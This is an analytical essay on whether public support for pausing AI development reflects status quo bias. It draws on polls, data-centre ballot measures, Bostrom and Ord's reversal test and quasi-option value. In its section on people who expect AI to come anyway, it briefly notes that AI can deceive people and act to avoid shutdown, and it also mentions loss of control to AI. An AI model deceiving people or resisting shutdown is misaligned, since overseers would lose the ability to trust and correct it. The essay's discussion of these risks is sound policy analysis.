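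Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause, where one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than 1,000, and they added that other technology leaders disagreed. But one of YouGov's versions included a short statement against the pause and still got 60% support and 21% opposition. The drop of 7 to 10 points could come from the wording, the sample or the way Rethink Priorities adjusted its figures to match the population. Even in the Rethink Priorities survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

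AIMS included a cleaner test, with one question about support for government regulation that slows AI development and another about opposition to it. On the first question 71% supported the regulation, and on the second 37% opposed it. These figures total 108%, but they should total at most 100%, because nobody can consistently support and oppose the same regulation.

In AIMS, 71% agreed with a statement in favour of regulation to slow AI, and 37% agreed with a statement against it. These figures add up to more than 100%, probably because some people agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose 8% do this, and everyone else takes a side and answers sincerely. If 68.5% of the sincere group support the regulation, then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.685 = 71% agree with the statement in favour, and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.315 = 37% agree with the statement against. Automatic agreement would then add only 2 or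 3 points to support. If some people had no opinion, more than 8% must have agreed automatically, but a majority for slowing AI would still be likely.

Respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey showed signs of the same habit. Among those who work on AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

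Other differences come from what a question emphasises. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for overseeing AI ranged from 78% in the most favourable framing to 59% in the least favourable, which described national-security tests of the most capable models. The 19-point gap reflects differences in both wording and policy, since testing models for security is narrower than overseeing AI in general. The institute notes that supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version.

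Few of these questions mention a downside of slowing AI. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a release from Demand Progress, which campaigns for such rules, cites two that do. In a September 2025 poll of 1,700 registered voters, 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. In a Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to put AI safety first even if development slowed. Both questions mentioned slower progress, so this downside cannot explain the 23-point gap. Many people who want safety may not want the government to supervise companies. "Slower progress" is also vague, and a question that mentioned later cures or a Chinese lead might get a different answer.

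### Which dangers persuade people

If dislike of unknown odds were the main reason people want to slow AI, the danger of extinction should be a persuasive argument, because its probability is the least known of all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of message on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction and similar risks, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling.

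Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups. Among those aged 18 to 24, they came fourth of six.

This method ranks messages against each other, but it does not measure whether any of them changes a person's view of a pause, because there was no control group that saw no message. With only three messages on each theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's average a lot, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. And people may find extinction unconvincing because they think it unlikely, not because its odds are unknown. In the Rethink Priorities poll, only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. So the test is weak evidence about ambiguity aversion, but it is a reason to doubt that most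 support for slowing AI comes from fear of an unknown chance of catastrophe. Much of it may come from familiar worries about work and family.

Most people also rarely think about AI policy. In the poll for Bores's group, AI ranked last of 13 issues that voters cared about. Elsey and Moss found in 2023 that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" formed on the spot because a pollster asked. Changing which option looks like the status quo may easily shift such weakly held views.

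### People who expect AI to come anyway

Surveys suggest that many people expect advanced AI without accepting it, although someone who believes that AI progress cannot be stopped might accept it as the status quo and give up on a pause. In the Bryson Gillette survey of 2025, 75% expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, which matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected superhuman AI. Yet 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it had been shown to be safe and controllable. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% agreed with both.

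Bryson Gillette also sorted people by how accurately they judged what AI can already do.

| Score on current AI abilities | Expect expert-level AI | Want it never, or only once it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 71% |
| Moderate | 74% | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 45% |

The groups that most expected AI were the least willing to accept it on present terms. Resignation would produce the opposite pattern, but this does not prove that calling AI inevitable has no effect. The score gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so the high scorers included people who had heard about the dangers. To separate the effect of expecting AI from the effect of fearing it, researchers would have to tell a random half of their sample that AI is coming whatever anyone does.

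### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Voters sided against data centres on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of the measures. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

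In these votes, status quo bias could work for or against a restriction. A restriction keeps a town without a data centre as it is, so attachment to familiar surroundings favours it. But where companies may already apply to build, a restriction also changes the rules, so a voter who is reluctant to act should oppose it. The results fit attachment to the place much better than attachment to the existing law.

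But there are other explanations. Opponents of data centers complain of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution. These harms fall on people who live nearby, while the benefits of AI go to users everywhere, so rejecting a project can be plain self-interest. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports a poll in which 18% named water as a major concern, 18% energy use and 14% wider damage to the environment. Only 14% said their main concern was a negative view of AI itself.

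The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results in the same direction from repeated interviews. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked people in February and March 2026, and again in June and July, whether they would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area".

| | Early 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
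| Support them | 21% | 14% |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |

Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, and by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part both times. Views of AI and its regulation did not change by more than chance could explain. A fixed attachment to the status quo cannot account for the rise either, since most people's surroundings were the same in summer as in spring. Something about data centres, or the news about them, must have changed.

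In the summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet the two groups opposed a data centre in their area at similar rates, 60% and 64% respectively. If people opposed data centres mainly because they opposed AI, that gap should be much wider.

Politicians have also treated limits on data centres and slowing AI as separate questions. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and that Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional one. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them", which would allow them elsewhere. A local ban moves construction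 to another town, so a voter can support it without wanting AI to slow down.

William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, wanted to pause both AI models and data centres. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that even a 5% chance of a disaster such as a bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker would be too great. In the running example, a 5% chance of catastrophe makes continuing worth 95, compared with 70 for the pause. Someone who measures gains and losses from 70 would choose the pause only if they weighed losses more than eight times as heavily as gains. But Lawrence also thinks AI could bring tremendous benefits, and if he expects a pause to delay them while losing little of their value, the pause might be worth 97 or 98 instead of 70. He would then be right to prefer it at 5% even if he weighed losses and gains equally.

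The votes also come from places where opponents got a measure onto the ballot, which may not resemble the rest of the country. To find out how much AI affected the results, researchers could ask people about a factory with the same demand for water and power. If they opposed it as strongly, the votes would be evidence almost entirely about building sites rather than AI.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

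YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute varied how they described a pause or slowdown, but in every version it was a change from the status quo. To measure status quo bias, researchers would also have to vary which option was the status quo. Since people know that no general pause is in force, the question could be about an imaginary country. One group would choose between a pause and continued development, with neither described as already in place. A second group would be told that development was under way, and a third that a pause had been in force for two years. Everything else would stay the same.

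If 60% of people chose the pause from a plain list, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formulas would predict that 67% would choose it when it was described as already in force, and 50% when development was described as under way. If people had settled views instead, about 60% of each group would choose the pause. A survey would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, and nearly 1,600 per group for a 5-point difference.

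The same experiment could test ambiguity aversion by varying how precisely the odds are stated. Some people would read that continued development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and others that experts put the chance anywhere from 5% to 45%. The pause would also have either a known result or a range of possible ones. Ambiguity-averse people should move away from whichever option has the range. Maltz and Romagnoli's results with bags of chips suggest that the status quo should matter more when only one option has unknown odds. Testing this means comparing one difference with another, so it would take a larger sample, about 800 people in each of four groups to detect a 10-point change in status quo bias.

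A few bets on Ellsberg's urns, with real prizes, would show which people dislike unknown odds in general. Participants should bet on both colours, to rule out pessimism about one of them. Ambiguity aversion is a good explanation of people's views on AI if those who avoid the unknown urn also turn against the option with the range, and a poor one if the two are unrelated. By Trautmann's count, only about 12% of people are clearly ambiguity averse, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about 240.

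If researchers told half of the sample that the imaginary country had picked its policy by lot, they would see how much people rely on the assumption that an existing policy has good reasons behind it. To test reluctance to act, they would need to separately vary whether the pause continues unless parliament votes to end it or ends unless parliament votes to extend it.

A statement that AI is inevitable is harder to test fairly. Telling people that other countries will build advanced AI regardless may make them resigned to it, but it also gives them a good reason to think a pause would fail. The researchers would need to ask people how likely the pause was to work, then compare those who gave similar answers. Any remaining drop in support would be closer to a measure of resignation, though resigned people may also talk themselves into thinking a pause would fail.

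Answers about an imaginary country may differ from votes about a real one. If a government ever adopts a pause, pollsters could interview the same people before and after it begins, as the Annenberg researchers did with data centres, and compare them with people in a similar country without one. The alarm that led to the pause would probably raise support in both countries. If support rose more in the country with the pause, that could be because people grow attached to a policy once it is in force, or because they have seen it work.

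## The reversal test and the charge of status quo bias

An experiment with imaginary countries could measure status quo bias in a whole population, but not whether the bias explains one person's opinion of a pause. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check an individual's reasoning for this bias. They count a preference for the status quo as bias only when a person mistakenly judges an option better because it is the existing one.

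### The original test

Bostrom and Ord use the example of human intelligence. Suppose doctors could raise it safely and cheaply through genetic engineering. Many people expect the results to be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead, and expect most of them to say no.

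Someone who believes that a little more intelligence would be worse than the present amount, and that a little less would be too, believes the present amount is a local optimum. When a quantity can take many values, very few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. She therefore needs to explain why it is. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

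Someone who opposes a change need not explain why the present level is best if she would welcome a change in the other direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it would give parents more control over what their children are like. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so he has no attachment to the present amount.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations that could justify keeping a present value:

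- **Adaptation.** Natural selection has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. This reasoning fails when conditions have changed, as with our taste for sugar, or when selection favoured something other than our welfare.
- **Switching costs.** The metric system is better than American units, but changing over might cost the United States more than it would gain.
- **Risk.** A change could turn out much worse than expected. It could also turn out much better, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.
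- **Whom morality concerns.** Some people think we have duties only to those who exist or will exist whatever we do. They may see no moral reason to bring cleverer people into the world instead.

Bostrom and Ord reject all four arguments as defences of the current level of human intelligence, but they accept that the current levels of some other traits pass the reversal test. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes and alter buildings.

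Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which deals with switching costs and risk differently. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists can offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy, and most people would say they should. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before it arrived unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if scientists had given the therapy to a healthy population, so a person who would let intelligence rise has a strong reason to favour the therapy even if there had been no poison.

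This works because "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and the poison case separates the two. A person who decides, all things considered, against adding poison has already allowed for the costs and dangers of having more intelligent people.

### The speed of AI progress

In the AP-NORC poll, 27% of Americans thought the pace of AI development was about right. Those who would reject both a slightly slower and a slightly faster pace need to explain why the present one is best, since it resulted from competition and nobody chose it.

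Adaptation is a weak explanation for why the current pace of AI development would be the best one. Competition selects for some speeds over others, but it rewards companies for staying ahead, much as evolution rewards animals for having offspring. Neither process selects for human welfare. The pace has also risen since 2024, by Epoch AI's measure. Someone who thinks today's pace is right must therefore think that the earlier pace was too slow, or that the best pace has risen by a similar amount.

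Switching costs and risk are better explanations. A country slightly ahead of a rival could lose its lead by slowing down and neglect safety by speeding up, so its best pace could be close to its present one. But to judge this, it would need to know how large its lead is and how much extra safety a slower pace would provide.

People can also miss a better speed by comparing the present one only with extremes. In the running example, continuing at the present speed is worth 75 and a pause 70. Suppose going much faster raised the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 35% and made a good future worth 102, because its benefits would arrive sooner. Going much faster would then be worth 0.65 × 102 = 66.3. The present speed is better than either extreme, but the moderate slowdown in the first section is better still, at 80.75. The reversal test concerns small changes in each direction, so showing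 that the present speed is better than a pause isn't enough to pass it.

### Why stop at today's capabilities

The reversal test can be applied to someone who wants a halt by varying how capable AI systems are. She thinks more capable systems would be bad, at least for now. If she also thinks it would not be good to withdraw today's best models and go back to those of 2023, she has to explain why today's level is the right one.

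Some supporters of a pause would gladly go back to less capable AI, so they pass the reversal test for the same reason as Sandel. Others can say that they want to delay more capable AI, not rule it out for good. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Supporters of this kind have to defend the claim that the next step would be safer later, rather than the claim that today's level of AI is best.

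A supporter of a pause can also argue that people know far more from experience about the harms of today's models than about those of the next generation. Withdrawing today's models would give up known benefits for a small gain in safety, while moving forward would add an unknown danger. This difference is real, but it also existed in 2020 and 2023, when a halt would have stopped much weaker systems. She therefore needs evidence that the next step differs from earlier ones. One good candidate is that AI now does a growing share of AI research.

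Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. The change from today's AI to superintelligence would be very large. A person can reject superintelligence without thinking that today's level is exactly right, because she may think the best level lies somewhere in between.

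### A pause already in force

Suppose that all countries agreed to a pause two years ago, that AI systems are as capable as they are now, and that someone proposes lifting the pause. A person who opposes starting a pause today should normally want to lift this one, and a person who wants a pause today should normally want to keep it. Someone who would oppose both starting a pause and lifting one looks biased toward the status quo.

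She may still have a good reason, because compute overhang could make lifting the pause dangerous. Suppose the jump in capability would raise the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 35%. Resuming development would then be worth 65 instead of 75, less than the 70 for keeping the pause, so she would be right to oppose both starting the pause and ending it. A test for bias would also have to assume that chips had stopped improving. Someone who follows Bewley's rule would also keep the status quo in both cases, but without judging it better, so Bostrom and Ord's definition of bias does not cover her.

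The double reversal test needs an outside event that changes the speed of progress. Suppose AI systems are about to double that speed by helping with research, as Amodei believes they have begun to do. Governments could hold progress to its present speed by capping the computing power that companies use for training. A few years later, the easy improvements run out and the boost disappears. If the cap stays, progress will fall to half its present speed. Someone who would keep the cap has a reason to want a slowdown now.

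The opposite case starts with a chip shortage that threatens to halve the speed of progress. Governments pay for new chip factories to keep progress steady. When the shortage ends, the speed of progress will double unless they close the new factories. Someone who would leave the factories open has a reason to want faster progress now.

A person who approves of both first steps can give four combinations of answers at the end.

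| Keep the cap? | Keep the factories? | What her answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She has a reason to favour slower progress |
| No | Yes | She has a reason to favour faster progress |
| No | No | She thinks the present speed is best and must say why |
| Yes | Yes | She seems attached to whatever policy is in force |

The last row shows a weakness in the double reversal test. Many people dislike undoing an existing arrangement, so someone may keep the cap or the factories out of the same bias the test is meant to remove. She would seem to favor slower progress if asked only about the cap, and faster progress if asked only about the factories. The test therefore needs both cases, and even then her answers show only which side has more to justify.

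### The charge against supporters of a pause

Opponents of a pause accuse its supporters of what some call the safe stasis fallacy, the belief that if technology stands still, society will too. They say supporters see a pause as the safe choice because they expect it to keep things as they are. They argue that a pause would stop only new systems, while companies would keep finding ways to automate work with existing ones and people would keep using them to spread false information. The world after a long pause would therefore differ from today's and might be worse. Opponents often cite nuclear power, where campaigners stopped new plants but demand for electricity kept growing, and power companies burned more coal.

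The second step is correct. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes it precise by separating two sources of danger. State hazard comes from using a system of a given ability and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger system that nobody yet understands. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. If that hazard is 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe during a one-year pause is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), about 11%.

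The first step describes only some supporters. Many want a pause because they fear one particular danger, loss of control over much stronger AI, and can accept that everything else will change in the meantime. The argument also shows only that a pause has dangers, not that they are greater than those of continuing. The nuclear example doesn't settle which are greater, since burning more coal has done great harm but was never likely to kill everyone. Public fear of nuclear power may also have made regulators strict and the industry safer, which a supporter of a pause could cite as evidence for her view.

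Critics also charge that supporters of a pause act on too little evidence. Some supporters argue that a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth almost any delay, because so many future lives are at stake. Critics reply that advanced AI might have better values than people do, in which case delay would risk entrenching present human values for a very long time, and the same stakes would favour going faster. With so little evidence about what AI systems will value, they say, delay has no better claim to be the default than acceleration. They add that a belief with a 51% chance of being right is a poor basis for a worldwide halt, since the next piece of evidence could reverse it.

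The point about 51% is an argument about switching costs. If being right about a pause gains as much as being wrong loses, a 51% chance of being right is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 2% of what is at stake, so a government should pause only if switching costs less than that. If the stakes are very high, 2% of them can easily exceed the cost of a short pause, though probably not the cost of a long one. This reasoning favors continuing only because continuing requires no switch.

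The point about values is weaker. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and people who delay AI can still change their minds, while AI systems that replaced them might never let anyone reconsider. A person may also object to the death of everyone alive without a theory about whose values are better. But the critics are right that hopes and fears about the very distant future are too uncertain to make caution the automatic choice.

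Some of those who favour faster development prefer to compare the lives at stake now. They would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. A rough calculation supports them. About 62 million people die each year, and with 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If AI would prevent all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay would have to reduce the risk by almost 0.8 percentage points a year to save more lives than were lost by waiting. AI would not prevent every death at once, so the real threshold is lower, and it falls much further if future generations count.

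### The charge against continued development

Supporters of a pause can bring a similar charge. People feel comfortable with continued development because AI has been improving for years and nothing terrible has happened. On this view, the comfort is misplaced because only the rate of improvement is familiar, and a steady rate leads to systems that nobody has experience with.

Gan notes that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, a rate that multiplies it about a thousandfold in five years. A person who wants this trend to continue because it feels normal is choosing a very large change. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the proposal to delay superintelligence, told Axios that the world is "on track for this really scary status quo". The forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI* criticizes some people for treating the arrival of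 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, as inevitable. People who see it that way never consider whether to build it.

Defenders of continued development reply that people have adapted to each new generation of AI so far. They add that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe mainly because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and that a halt would interrupt this process. This is a good argument as long as the mistakes are survivable. Engineers learned from plane crashes because the rest of the world survived to study them, but nobody could learn that way from an AI system that had taken control.

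Like its counterpart, the charge does not apply to many of the people it is aimed at. Bostrom emphasises how bad the present is for people who are ill or dying, so his case for superintelligence does not depend on the trend being familiar. Someone who wants AI because it may cure diseases wants a different world, and would probably be glad to hear that continued development leads to one.

### Whether a pause is easier to undo

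The main reply in defense of a pause is that people can lift it if it proves a mistake, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the underlying idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that expects to learn more has an extra reason to wait before doing something irreversible. Economists call this added value of waiting quasi-option value.

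In the running example, suppose a short pause reveals for certain whether the next AI systems would be catastrophic, but the delay reduces the value of a good AI future from 100 to 95. If the systems prove safe, development resumes. If not, the pause continues until they are safe and is still worth 70.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue now | 0.75 × 100 = 75 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then continue | 0.75 × 95 = 71.25 |
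| Pause, learn the answer, then decide | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 70 = 88.75 |

The quasi-option value is 17.5, the difference between the last two rows. Someone who ignored the chance to learn would continue at once and give up 13.75 points. A person can therefore favour a pause for the chance to learn, without the ambiguity aversion, loss aversion or status quo bias that critics blame.

Quasi-option value is never negative, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the common misreading that waiting is therefore always the right choice. Irreversibility is a reason against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, if the delay lowered the pause's value by 25 points instead of 5, the pause with learning would be worth 73.75. Its quasi-option value would still be 3.75, but continuing at once would be better, at 75.

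The argument also depends on learning something during the pause. If finding the answer were uncertain, the pause would beat continuing only if the chance of finding it was above about 21%. Gan makes the same point about safety research. In his scenario, which uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, researchers must make the last system about 57 times safer to keep the danger below an agreed monthly limit. That takes about 17 months if they use all of a company's computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the company can delay for 12 months before a rival catches up, so it has 30 months in all. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could both stay within the limit and meet the deadline.

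If the safety work is productive enough, the company can do it first and then follow its original development path with a smaller share of its growing computing power. In one version that only just meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 75% is an estimate based on judgment, and Gan does not model the rival's behaviour. But his scenario shows that more time for safety helps very little if nobody knows how to use it.

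Researchers may also need stronger systems to learn from. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if only development can produce the information, the case for some development gets stronger. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies under the sea, but it can drill a few test wells before building a whole field, so the amount of development needed matters as much as whether any is needed. The equivalent for AI would be to train a stronger system and study it in isolation before releasing it. In some of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach advanced AI sooner than expected and then pause, because safety work goes fastest when researchers have the actual system. That plan is reasonable only if training the system is much less dangerous than releasing it.

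*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that some economists' models assume that evidence arrives with time, while others assume that it comes only from adopting the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two assumptions. In their model, a company scales up a technology that cannot be scaled back, and it may know more than the regulator about the dangers and care less about them. The regulator sets a cap for each period and revises it as evidence comes in. They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows. Among the policies that give this guarantee, it is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. The model has no rival countries, and the regulator starts with a single probability that the technology is good. Still, an adaptive limit is a good answer to the reversal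 test, because its supporters do not have to defend any one speed as best.

One limit of the reply for pausing is that a pause may be hard to lift, as Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Bostrom adds that a government could also decide each year that next year would be a better time to launch, much as people who have decided to swim often balk at the cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one body controlled the timing.

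Suppose a pause that nobody can ever lift is worth 40, the low end of the range used earlier. Even if the pause were sure to reveal the answer, it would beat continuing only if the chance of getting stuck in it were below about 28%. If it had an even chance of revealing the answer, the chance of getting stuck would have to be below 12.5%. So the design of the pause matters a great deal, since it affects that chance. A leading company that halts alone is unlikely to get stuck, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent.

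Bostrom warns that if governments pause too early and nothing useful comes of it, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Some supporters of a pause want to start now because building support and drafting laws takes years. The two positions are partly compatible, since governments could prepare a pause now without starting it.

The other limit is that some losses during a pause are irreversible too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. If a pause delayed a medical breakthrough by a year, some of the 62 million people who die in that year would have lived without the delay. Irreversibility therefore doesn't count only in favour of a pause. But extinction would also kill the people waiting for the cure, so the comparison depends on how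 much each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction.

### Motives on both sides

Each side also accuses the other of believing what suits it. In an exchange about *What if we just didn't build AGI*, one commenter accepted that people who want faster development may have motives to play down the dangers, but argued that people who want a pause may have motives to play down the benefits. He saw no reason to think either side was much more prone to denial. Some campaigners make a similar accusation against AI safety researchers who share their fears but want to save a pause for the right moment, saying that these researchers are making excuses for working with AI companies.

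A person's motives are a reason to check their evidence more carefully, but do not show that their conclusion is false. An employee with shares in an AI company may be right that a pause would fail, and a longtime campaigner for a pause may be right that it would work.

The commenter thought a selection effect was a better-founded worry. Suppose ten developers each estimate the danger honestly, and their estimates differ by chance. If any one of them can build the system alone, the most optimistic will do so, even if the other nine think it too dangerous. If any one party can instead block a decision, the most worried decides for everyone. Either result can be a mistake even if nobody is biased. Today any leading company may start a more capable training run without asking its rivals, so the effect favours continued development. If a treaty could be lifted only by unanimous agreement, the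 effect would favour the pause.
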